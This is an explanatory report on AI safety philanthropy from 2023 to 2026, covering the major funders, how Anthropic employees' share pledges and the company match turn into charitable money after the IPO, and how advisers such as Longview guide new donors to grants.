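# Advisers and pooled funds for newly wealthy AI safety donors, 2023 to 2026

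## The donors, the advisers and AI safety funding after 2022

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI systems. AI companies and government institutes do some of this work, and charitable gifts pay for most of the rest. For years, a handful of donors made nearly all of those gifts. Between 2023 and 2026, a second group of donors emerged, people who had become rich through technology companies, especially AI companies. The sums at stake grew again when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. A small industry has developed around these donors. It consists of advisers, who help them choose grants, and funds, which choose grants for them.

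### What the money buys

AI safety funding is spent mostly on employing people. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) uses tax returns to compare total spending with wages at two research nonprofits. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, with the rest going to expenses such as payroll taxes, offices, travel and computing time. As a rule of thumb, McAleese estimates that an employee costs about twice their gross salary, so ten researchers earning $200,000 each would cost about $4 million a year.

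Budgets have grown quickly. In July 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), made a general-support grant of $460,000 to the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In 2025 FAR.AI secured commitments of over $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving now urges the groups it trusts to request more money, including for computing time and competitive salaries. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) it reported that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood alone.

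The funded work extends beyond laboratory-style research. Open Philanthropy's examples of good grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) include Cybench, a Stanford test of how well AI models can hack; Epoch AI's public data on AI progress; think-tank work on the security of AI hardware; and BlueDot Impact's online courses, which had trained more than 4,500 people.

### How one couple came to carry the field

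Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Tuna is a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Most of their giving has gone to causes other than AI. Forbes India reported that they had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health. It put Moskovitz's remaining fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's separate assets at roughly $10 billion.

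Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly joined them in 2022. He was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide where a gift does the most good. His Future Fund opened that February. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million within the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. McAleese estimates that about $32 million had gone to AI safety projects by August. He puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for all of 2023 at $46 million, so the Future Fund was already giving on a similar scale.

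The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022, and in their open letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported the resignation the next morning, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day. McAleese notes that recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) put the total loss across all effective altruist causes at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected a year earlier, so most of the loss was money that nobody had received yet.

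By the summer of 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth was hearing that grantmakers had more projects worth funding than money to fund them, the reverse of earlier years. Open Philanthropy was an exception, because it had money but too few staff to distribute it. In September 2023, only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical safety research.

The AI safety field came to depend on Good Ventures gradually after FTX failed. The collapse removed the only other donor who had talked of giving at Good Ventures' scale. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023 by McAleese's count, not so far behind Open Philanthropy. The gap then widened as Open Philanthropy grew. In late 2024 Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*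 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often 80% of the funding of an organisation it supported.

Todd had just served as a recommender in an SFF grant round, where he saw how this affected groups that Good Ventures did not favor. The foundation had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. It could not easily fund other kinds, because the law bars foundations from giving to political campaigns and many think tanks outside the United States did not want to look like an American project. He guessed that such groups could reach about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. SFF gave out over $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but he thought gaps remained.

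In October 2025 Open Philanthropy conceded that it and Good Ventures made up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and that it had been slow to back technical safety research, where a smaller fund had moved first. It also said that many of its best grantees want no single donor to supply most of their budget, which limits how much it can usefully give. If a group caps Good Ventures, the field's richest donor, at half of its budget, each dollar the group raises elsewhere lets Good Ventures give about one more.

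### The new donors

In 2023 Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, knew of perhaps $20 million to $100 million in additional AI safety donations for the following year, according to *Observations on the funding landscape*, which called the estimate very rough.

Some of the newcomers founded technology companies, such as Patrick Collison of Stripe. He is among the donors who committed more than $200 million to Coefficient Giving's programmes in 2025, though the two large shared funds that Forbes India describes are for lead poisoning and economic growth, not AI. Others come from finance. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023. The German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years.

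The third group, staff of AI companies who hold shares, could substantially change how much money is available. One reader of Todd's post replied that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of OpenAI stock than planned, in order to donate quickly. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, valued those promises at up to $37.8 billion together, using Forbes's estimate of each founder's stake and a company valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and Longview has given to its publisher.) Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that, unlike in 2022, a bankruptcy court would have no reason to claw back donations that came from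 honestly earned stock, even if AI shares crashed.

### From a promise to a grant

Money can pass through several hands between a shareholder and a research group. Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns shares worth $10 million and announces that she will give away half. This is a **pledge**, a stated intention to give, and it is binding only if its terms make it so. The best-known pledge in these circles, the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least 10% of income, is not legally binding. At this point the engineer has pledged $5 million, but no charity has received any of it.

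Next she puts $2 million of shares into a **donor-advised fund**, a kind of charitable account. She cannot take the gift back, and she gets her tax deduction immediately. But she may wait years before recommending a grant to a working charity, and until then the money doesn't fund any researcher's salary.

The donor then hires a **philanthropic adviser** or, more often, just calls one. The adviser looks into a dozen organisations and proposes five. The donor makes the decision herself, picking two and giving them $600,000 from her account. The adviser will report the $600,000 as "money moved", whether or not she would have given it anyway. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising over 20 individual AI safety donors in this way, and it invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

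Finally she sends $400,000 to a **pooled fund**, which collects money from several donors and whose managers choose the grants. Such funds can draw on many small donors. The Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the adviser Longview, had 2,000 contributors, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, though Longview is now closing it. Longview also runs private funds for people giving more than $100,000, and reports on those only to the donors.

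If the pooled fund has not yet spent her $400,000, working organisations have received $600,000, which is 12% of what she pledged and 30% of what she put into the account. Either figure can fairly be called conversion, the share of promised or contributed money that has reached working organisations by a given date, so it matters a good deal which one a speaker means.

### Who gives how much

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest public tally. Manifund, an open platform for funding projects, publishes it and keeps it up to date. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in US dollars.

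| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser, mainly Good Ventures money | $409M | $1B | Staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser with its own pooled funds | $60M | $200M | Aim on a hiring page, since removed |
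| Macroscopic | Swiss grantmaking nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M | Job posting |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, in 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Results of the main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast |
| AISTOF | Pooled fund | ~$15M | $40M | Private communication |
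| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Training group that also makes small grants | $0 | $11M | Projection from the year so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Beckers's grant programme | no figure | ~$10M | Manifund's estimate |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | $6M | $8M | Projection from the year so far |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the older fund closed |

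Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. The least certain of the large figures is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had published no list of them by November. AISTOF's $15 million for 2025 is also a guess, as are the estimates in the last column. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its areas of interest, which include animal welfare, and Astralis spoke of "mobilising" $100 million, which may not mean granting it. The guesses can also change quickly. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's figure by doubling a half-year rise on Longview's website, which gives about $350 million, while the November edition has $200 million.

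Estimates of Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety funding differ. Manifund added up two public grant lists and got $409 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024.

The same dollar can also appear in two rows of the table. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left. Most of that went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so it appears to be counted twice. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture. That seems right for the totals, since the overlaps it names are small compared with Coefficient Giving's billion.

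The table also makes the field look less dependent on Moskovitz than it is, because its rows list organisations and not donors. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% of the 2025 column to 54% of the 2026 one, but Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If the Coefficient Giving forecast in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* holds, the $1 billion is Good Ventures money, and other donors' gifts will add to it. Much of the apparent spread comes from the OpenAI Foundation's row, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it. The July edition's compiler was struck that the big funders other than this foundation had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had brought in little money from newly persuaded donors.

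Two questions remain about the people who are supposed to bring in the new money. The first question is whether advisers urge donors to give fast because of short timelines, the belief that AI able to transform the world will probably arrive within a few years, or for other reasons. In 2023, *Observations on the funding landscape* argued that short timelines and a temporary shortage of funds both favoured giving sooner, and a donor could accept the second argument while rejecting the first. The second question is how much of the pledged money has become grants. In 2024 Todd had heard that Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund was starting to make larger grants. The fund at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but by November 2026 the announcement had gone from its website, and it seemed to Manifund that the money had never materialised.

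## How company shares become money a charity can spend

A research group cannot pay salaries in Anthropic shares. An employee has to give the shares away, somebody has to sell them, and both steps are subject to rules about timing. To see where the money can get stuck, imagine a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2022 and received 100,000 shares. (All share counts and prices below allow for the split of 17 September 2026, when Anthropic turned each old share into ten new ones.)

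### One employee's shares

The researcher's 100,000 shares vest, which means they become hers in instalments while she stays at the company. If she leaves early, she loses any that haven't vested. Anthropic's matching plan applies to gifts of vested shares, so a recent hire may have pledged a lot and still have little to give.

In 2022 Anthropic's job board advertised a 3:1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The researcher pledges the maximum of 50,000 shares. Her pledge doesn't transfer any shares, and Anthropic adds its shares only after she donates hers. If she changes her mind before donating, charities get neither her 50,000 shares nor the 150,000 Anthropic would have added.

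Later hires get a smaller match. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* quotes the terms from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a US company files before listing its shares. For staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, the company gives one non-voting share for each share donated. Earlier hires keep the 3:1 rate. Anthropic also came to limit the newer match to a quarter of the grant, according to its careers page. A colleague who joined in 2025 with the same 100,000 shares could therefore send at most 50,000 to charity, including the match, while the researcher can send 200,000.

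An employee who is ready to give will probably use a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with companies that run these accounts, including Daffy, according to an Associated Press article on WFTV's website. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that employees donated in August 2026, and it paid the match in October with about 28 million shares. Protos divided the expense by the number of shares and found that the board then valued a share at about $71.43. Employees would have donated about 9 million shares in August if Anthropic matched every gift at 3:1, or about 28 million if it matched every gift at 1:1.

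The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no votes. This should not matter to a charity, because Class N shares have the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares and generally convert into them when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

A bigger obstacle is the lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. It can delay the researcher's gift, and it may also delay the sale of shares she has already given. Under the prospectus, the lock-up covers shares that existing shareholders held before the listing, including any that a donor-advised fund received in August. Such a fund may hold a large gift for months before it can sell the shares.

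Once the fund has sold the shares, the researcher can recommend a grant, though she may wait years to do so. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told the Associated Press that he expects this younger generation to give more quickly, though his firm benefits if the accounts look useful. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also sees reasons for AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier donors, but he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

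### Why she gives shares instead of cash

Suppose a researcher owns one share that cost her almost nothing and is worth $126, the closing price on 4 December 2026. If she sells it before donating, she owes capital gains tax on nearly the whole amount. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers* puts the tax at about 37%, which would leave her about $79 to donate. If she gives the share to a donor-advised fund instead, she owes no tax on the gain. The fund is a charity and also owes none when it sells, so the full $126 is available for grants.

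Longterm Wiki's rate is about right for a top earner in California, though the site is largely machine-written and a weak source on tax law. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20%, a federal surtax on investment income adds 3.8%, and California's top rate is 13.3%, for a total of 37.1%.

The match makes the difference much larger. Anthropic matches donated shares, so if the researcher sells first and gives the cash, she also loses three matching shares worth $378 in total. She can keep $79 for herself or put $504 into a charitable account whose grants she recommends. For someone hired in 2025, the choice is between $79 and $252. The earlier terms could appeal even to employees who aren't especially selfless, which probably helps explain why so many early staff pledged.

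The tax saving is smaller for some newer staff. Anthropic now grants many restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. US law taxes the value of those shares as wages when the employee receives them, and only the growth after that is a capital gain. Someone who receives shares worth $83 each and donates them when they are worth $126 avoids capital gains tax on $43 a share.

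A donor can also deduct the gift from her taxable income. According to Longterm Wiki, the deduction is smaller for shares given before a listing than for the same shares given afterwards at the full market price. Anthropic's own valuation of $71.43 per share included a discount because the shares could not yet be traded publicly. Federal law also caps the deduction for gifts of appreciated shares at 30% of a year's income, though the donor can carry the excess forward for up to five years. She can therefore deduct more of a large gift in a year when her income is high, such as one in which she sells many of her other shares. Both rules give an employee some reason to wait for the listing, even if she thinks the work is urgent.

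### When she can sell

Before November 2026 Anthropic's staff had only occasional chances to sell their shares. In 2025 the company offered to buy back shares from current and former employees who had at least two years of service. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million, at a price that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. That was $5.61 a share. The researcher could have sold 20,000 shares for about $112,000. On 4 December 2026 the same shares were worth $2.5 million, so an employee who sold in 2025 to donate quickly missed a large gain, although nobody could have counted on it.

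Shareholders had a second chance to sell in April 2026, through a tender offer (an arranged sale at a fixed price) of up to $6 billion at $25.91 a share. Protos lists chief executive Dario Amodei among the sellers.

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Anthropic sold 956.35 million of the 980 million shares on offer, the Indian newspaper Mint reported in *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.65 million, for about $2 billion.

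Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company, early in 2027. After that, most will need a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around quarterly results. The US securities regulator requires a wait of at least 30 days before the first sale under such a plan, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises some of the employees, said companies have generally reserved such rules for senior staff.

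| Date | Chance to sell | Price per share | Limit for an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Company buyback | $5.61 | 20% of shares, at most $2M, after two years' service |
| April 2026 | Tender offer | $25.91 | Not public |
| 19 November 2026 | First day of trading | $83 at listing | 10% of shares |
| Early 2027 | After the first quarterly results | Market price | A further 35% |
| From spring 2027 | Advance trading plans | Market price | The rest, as the lock-up allows |

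This timetable fits the Associated Press report that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the results come out in late January and an employee signs a plan that week, a 60-day wait ends in late March.

The researcher can sell 10,000 shares in the first window and another 35,000 in the second. If gifts count towards the same limits, as the Associated Press report suggests, and she gave nothing before the listing, then by early 2027 she could have given at most 45,000 of the 50,000 shares she pledged, and only if she had sold none to buy a house. An unfinished pledge at that point would therefore not be evidence that she had broken her promise.

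Other insiders are also waiting for their shares to be released. *Anthropic Aktie*, from the German investor site AktienCheck, gives dates for the releases in the prospectus. Up to 303 million shares can be sold from 15 December, up to 303 million more from 5 January, and up to 353 million more from each of 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow two trading days after the annual results. The largest release, about 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that these numbers are maximums and nobody has to sell. But heavy early selling would lower the price for donors whose shares are released later.

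The share price has already moved a great deal. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached $115.10, and closed at just over $97, 17% above the listing price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares closed at $88.30 the next day. They fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 a day later, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They then recovered to end 4 December at $126.00 (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*). In the nine days after that low, the value of the researcher's 50,000 shares and their match rose from $14.8 million to $25.2 million, and a charity would have been unwise to base its budget on either figure.

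### What makes up the $156 billion

The largest published estimate of how much Anthropic's IPO could direct to charity is up to $156 billion, from the technology site TechCrunch. At about $95 a share, TechCrunch valued employees' pledges at $23 billion, the company match at $53 billion, and a company fund at about $80 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

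TechCrunch had to infer the value of the pledges. According to the S-1, Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. The number of shares employees pledged depends on how much of that reserve is for 3:1 matches, and TechCrunch's figures imply about 84%. Those 462 million shares would match 154 million employee shares, and the remaining 88 million would match another 88 million at 1:1. That makes 242 million pledged shares, worth about $23 billion at $95 a share. If the whole reserve were for 3:1 matches, the pledges would be worth about $17 billion, and if it were all for 1:1 matches, about $52 billion.

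The table repeats the sum at the listing price and at the price on 4 December. It also shows the Anthropic founders' pledge, which TechCrunch's total leaves out. Amounts are rounded and in billions of dollars.

| Source of money | Shares | At $83 | At $95 | At $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges | 242M | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Company match | 550M | 46 | 52 | 69 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850M | 71 | 81 | 107 |
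| TechCrunch's total | 1,642M | 136 | 156 | 207 |
| Founders' pledge | about 1,350M | 112 | 128 | 170 |

In the two weeks after the listing, the rising share price alone added about $70 billion to the total value of the pledged shares, and a falling price could reduce it just as fast.

The founders' pledge is the largest promise in the table. The Associated Press valued it at $112 billion at the listing price, about three times Transformer's top figure from March. The founders still own the shares and could change their minds. Their lock-up is longer than the employees'. They may transfer up to 29% of the locked-up shares after the first-quarter results in 2027, or from 17 May at the latest, and must generally hold the rest until the third-quarter results or mid-November 2027. If the lock-up covers their whole stakes, little more than a third of what they promised could reach a charity before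 autumn 2027.

It is also unclear exactly what the founders pledged. Hürriyet Daily News describes it as 80% of their wealth, while the Associated Press and Reuters describe it as 80% of their equity. The two amounts are close while nearly all of a founder's wealth is Anthropic stock, but the difference grows as founders sell shares. Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, and a pledge of equity might not cover that cash.

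More than half of TechCrunch's total is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and no employee or outside donor controls that money. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to the fund. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* that Anthropic planned to set up the fund as a limited liability company it wholly owns. Moving shares into the fund therefore differs from giving them to an independent charity. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, and that it will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. AI safety groups may get some of the fund's money, but these plans don't guarantee it.

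The fund could also grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to it each time the company's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share, and the shares closed $1.50 above that on 4 December. Another 2% would be about 340 million shares, worth $43 billion at that day's price. The board decides whether to add them, so a brief rise above the threshold may not increase the fund.

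Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. The shares in the table total about 3 billion, or 18% of the 16.9 billion Protos counts overall. The two percentages are close, which suggests that TechCrunch's estimate is roughly the right size. Part of the gap may be shares that employees gave, and Anthropic matched, before it calculated the reserve.

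Philanthropic advisers can most easily reach the money from employees' pledges and the match on them, because many separate people decide where it goes. At $126 a share, the pledges and match are worth about $100 billion. If TechCrunch's split is right, staff on the 3:1 terms account for 616 million of the 792 million shares, or 78%. There are probably several hundred of these staff, since they received their offers before 17 May 2024 and Anthropic had only a little over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 buyback.

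Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees. He expects many strangers to ask people like them for money as soon as their wealth becomes known. He said his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than his direct contacts with employees.

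## How advisers take a new donor to a first grant

Someone who has just sold company shares can write to research groups directly or ask an adviser to find groups to fund. The best-documented adviser in AI safety is Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018 and Simran Dhaliwal now runs. Longview charges its clients nothing, according to *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other donors pay its running costs. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave it almost $16 million in October 2024.

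Longview's original clients give more than $1 million a year and may later give far more. Many have to learn about AI risk from the beginning. In early 2025 Longview added a smaller service for people who give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it.

### Finding donors

Longview Philanthropy relies heavily on introductions. When it announced the smaller service, it asked readers to introduce anyone who had over $100,000 to give, and promised to follow the introducer's wishes on how to approach the person. It was even more eager to meet donors on the scale of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth.

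Longview also meets potential donors in groups. It held a session for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of an unnamed technology company in February 2025. Such a session might be a dinner, or a talk on AI followed by questions. Longview wrote that both had gone very well, but did not say how many people came or whether any of them gave money. Group sessions let Longview, which had two AI grantmakers, reach many people with little staff time.

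The richest donors get longer events. Longterm Wiki's *Community*, a stored copy of Longview Philanthropy's events page, describes a two-day closed summit in New Jersey in October 2025, where leading philanthropists met nuclear weapons experts. This is almost certainly the summit that Longview says its nuclear team organised that year for Giving Pledge signatories and their peers. Longview can evidently attract billionaires to its events, although this one was about nuclear weapons rather than AI.

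Longview's ties to the Giving Pledge extend beyond one summit. Three donors signed the Pledge after Longview introduced them to it, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*, and a member of the Pledge's staff sits on Longview's advisory board.

By the end of November 2026, Longview Philanthropy had published a rule against taking donations from frontier AI companies, their founders or board members, or any foundation those people control. The 9 November copy of its *About* page, from ten days before Anthropic's listing, doesn't include the rule, although Longview may have followed it before writing it down. The rule closes Longview's funds to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have made the largest pledge. It doesn't mention ordinary employees. It covers only donations, so Longview could perhaps still advise a founder who gave money directly to research groups.

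### From the first call to the first payment

A donor using the smaller service first has a call with Dhaliwal or one of the AI grantmakers, or both. They ask what she wants to fund. They also ask where she lives and what industry she works in, because some groups can accept money only from certain donors.

A client who is new to the subject and plans to give millions begins with something like a private course. Longview offers a series of expert-led lessons, briefings and residential summits. The lessons can cover AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy, so a client who came because of AI may end up funding work on nuclear weapons. Longview also introduces clients to researchers and other philanthropists, which lets them compare the adviser's opinions with other people's, although Longview chooses whom they meet.

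To find grants to recommend, Longview's grantmakers draw up a long list of projects from their own research and contacts, then investigate the most promising in two stages, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. Suppose a small group wants $800,000 to test whether AI models can hide their abilities. In the first stage, the grantmakers ask what the tests would achieve, how competent the group's leaders are, why the project might fail and whether it could do harm. They also ask what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. If Coefficient Giving would pay for the whole project anyway, the client's $800,000 would only free Coefficient Giving's money for something else. In the second stage, the grantmakers settle the remaining questions, set the budget and write down predictions about the results.

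Longview recommends a grant only if at least two members of its team consider it exceptional. In early 2025 its AI grantmaking team had two members, Aidan O'Gara and Zach Freitas-Groff, so either both had to consider an AI grant exceptional or one had to persuade a colleague from outside the AI team.

The adviser gives the donor a written report that explains how the project should lead to results and includes the best case against the grant, which a donor new to the field could hardly write herself. The report also gives probabilities for its predictions. For the imaginary testing group, it might give a 60% chance that two AI companies will use the tests within a year. The donor can later use that prediction to judge both her adviser and the group she funded.

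If the donor then approves the grant, Longview checks how the group governs itself, whether it has registered with the right regulator and whether it expects any major changes. The donor can pay from her own foundation or through a donor-advised fund. Longview can also pay for a project from one of its pooled funds. The group signs a letter to confirm that the money has arrived, and agrees to answer later questions from the donor or Longview.

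After the payment, Longview checks in with the group regularly. Its grantmakers ask whether the grant has done any good, how the results compare with what they expected and whether they would make the same grant again. They do a new investigation before renewing it. The people who recommended the grant also evaluate it, which is the weakness of this arrangement.

Longview describes the process without saying how long it takes. A donor who already accepts the case and picks from finished recommendations could probably make a first grant soon after the first call. Someone who starts with lessons and a summit might need many months.

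### What the smaller service leaves out

The table compares the two services as Longview described them in early 2025.

| | Over $1 million a year | Over $100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI risk | Often has to learn the subject | Already accepts the case |
| Education | Tailored to the donor | None, apart from possible group talks |
| Meetings | Introductions to experts and other donors | An introductory call and possible group dinners |
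| Grants | Recommendations as part of a full advising service | The AI team's top recommendations, matched to the donor |
| Checks and payment | Due diligence and help with logistics | Not listed |
| Results | Assessment of impact | Not listed |

Longview had an obvious reason to leave out the lessons, since these donors did not need them. It did not explain the other omissions, but they were probably meant to save staff time. Ten people giving $100,000 each need far more attention than one person giving $1 million, and Longview said the richest donors were still its main focus. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* attributes most of Longview's impact to its advice to major donors.

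The smaller donors probably lost less than the table suggests. They mainly gave up personal attention, because their recommendations came from the same team that served the larger donors. They could also put money into Longview's private Frontier AI Fund and leave the choice of grants to its managers. Longview argued that smaller donors were worth serving because they could fund projects the largest funders leave short of money.

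The gap between the services narrowed during 2025. By the end of the year, Longview Philanthropy mainly offered donors above $100,000 access to its private funds, but it also advertised personal giving strategies, conversations with its grantmakers and help with due diligence. It still treated $1 million as a dividing line in August 2026, when its homepage, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, promised tailored education and reports on results to donors above that level.

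Neither service quite suits employees of AI companies. If the Anthropic researcher who owned 100,000 shares gives 10,000 of them and Anthropic matches the gift at 3:1, her charitable account will hold about $5 million at the price of 4 December 2026. She could give away $1 million a year for five years, which makes her a major donor. But she has worked on AI for years and doesn't need to be persuaded that it might be dangerous. She is more likely to lack the time to investigate research groups. During 2025, Longview worked extensively with donors who already accepted the risks, helping them to choose better grants, give sooner or give more.

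### How much money Longview moves

Longview's AI team grew from two grantmakers in early 2025 to six at the start of 2026. Together with Longview's four nuclear grantmakers, that made ten, up from four a year earlier. Longview had 24 staff in total in late 2025 and planned to have more than 35 in 2026. By the end of November 2026, its website listed 35 staff, ten of them in AI grantmaking.

Late in 2025 Longview said it had directed over $50 million that year to more than 50 projects. It later put the total above $60 million, more than twice the figure for 2024, which suggests that it directed about $30 million in 2024. Longview had thought that $20 million to $100 million in extra AI safety donations was possible for 2024. Its total was near the bottom of that range, even if all of it went to AI safety and would not have gone there otherwise.

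Some of Longview's $60 million went to work outside AI safety, because its totals include its nuclear programme, which helped to launch a $10 million funding consortium in 2025. Manifund's table of AI safety funders lists the full $60 million, so it overstates Longview's AI safety grants for that year by an unknown amount.

It is also hard to know how much of the growth is new money for AI safety. If Longview teaches a billionaire about AI risk and she makes her first grant in the field, that money might well have gone to a hospital otherwise. An AI company employee who had already decided to give $500,000 would probably have given it to some AI safety group without an adviser, though Longview may have helped him find a better group or give a year earlier. Both gifts count in full as money moved, and a growing share of Longview's work has been with donors who, like the employee, had already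 decided to give.

Manifund's July estimate of about $350 million for Longview in 2026 is probably too high. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and Manifund doubled that rise. This works only if the website was up to date at the end of 2025, and it almost certainly wasn't. Longview moved about $30 million in 2024 and more than $60 million in 2025, which already exceeds $89 million without counting 2018 to 2023, when Longview was also advising donors.

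Longview may instead update the total only occasionally. If the $89 million figure dates from the end of 2024, about $60 million of the later rise came in 2025. That leaves $117 million for the first half of 2026, or $234 million for the year if the second half is the same. If the $89 million also left out 2024, the estimate for the year falls to about $175 million. Longview once gave a goal of $200 million on a hiring page, which lies between these two estimates. That was only a goal, and a single very large gift could distort any of these estimates, but about $200 million across all of Longview's causes is more believable than $350 million.

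A larger team has also let Longview invite proposals for new projects. In 2025 it asked for proposals on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have feelings) and on hardware that could help enforce rules about AI. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) was a bigger call, on the danger that AI could let a small group control everyone else. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and applications closed on 2 July 2026. Such calls give a new donor more projects to consider, but they also mean that the adviser has helped shape the projects it recommends.

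People disagree about whether a shortage of advisers is holding back new donors' money. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argued that for each grantmaker Coefficient Giving doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. It projected that a new AI grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year. If Longview moved $200 million in 2026, its ten AI and four nuclear grantmakers would average about $14 million each.

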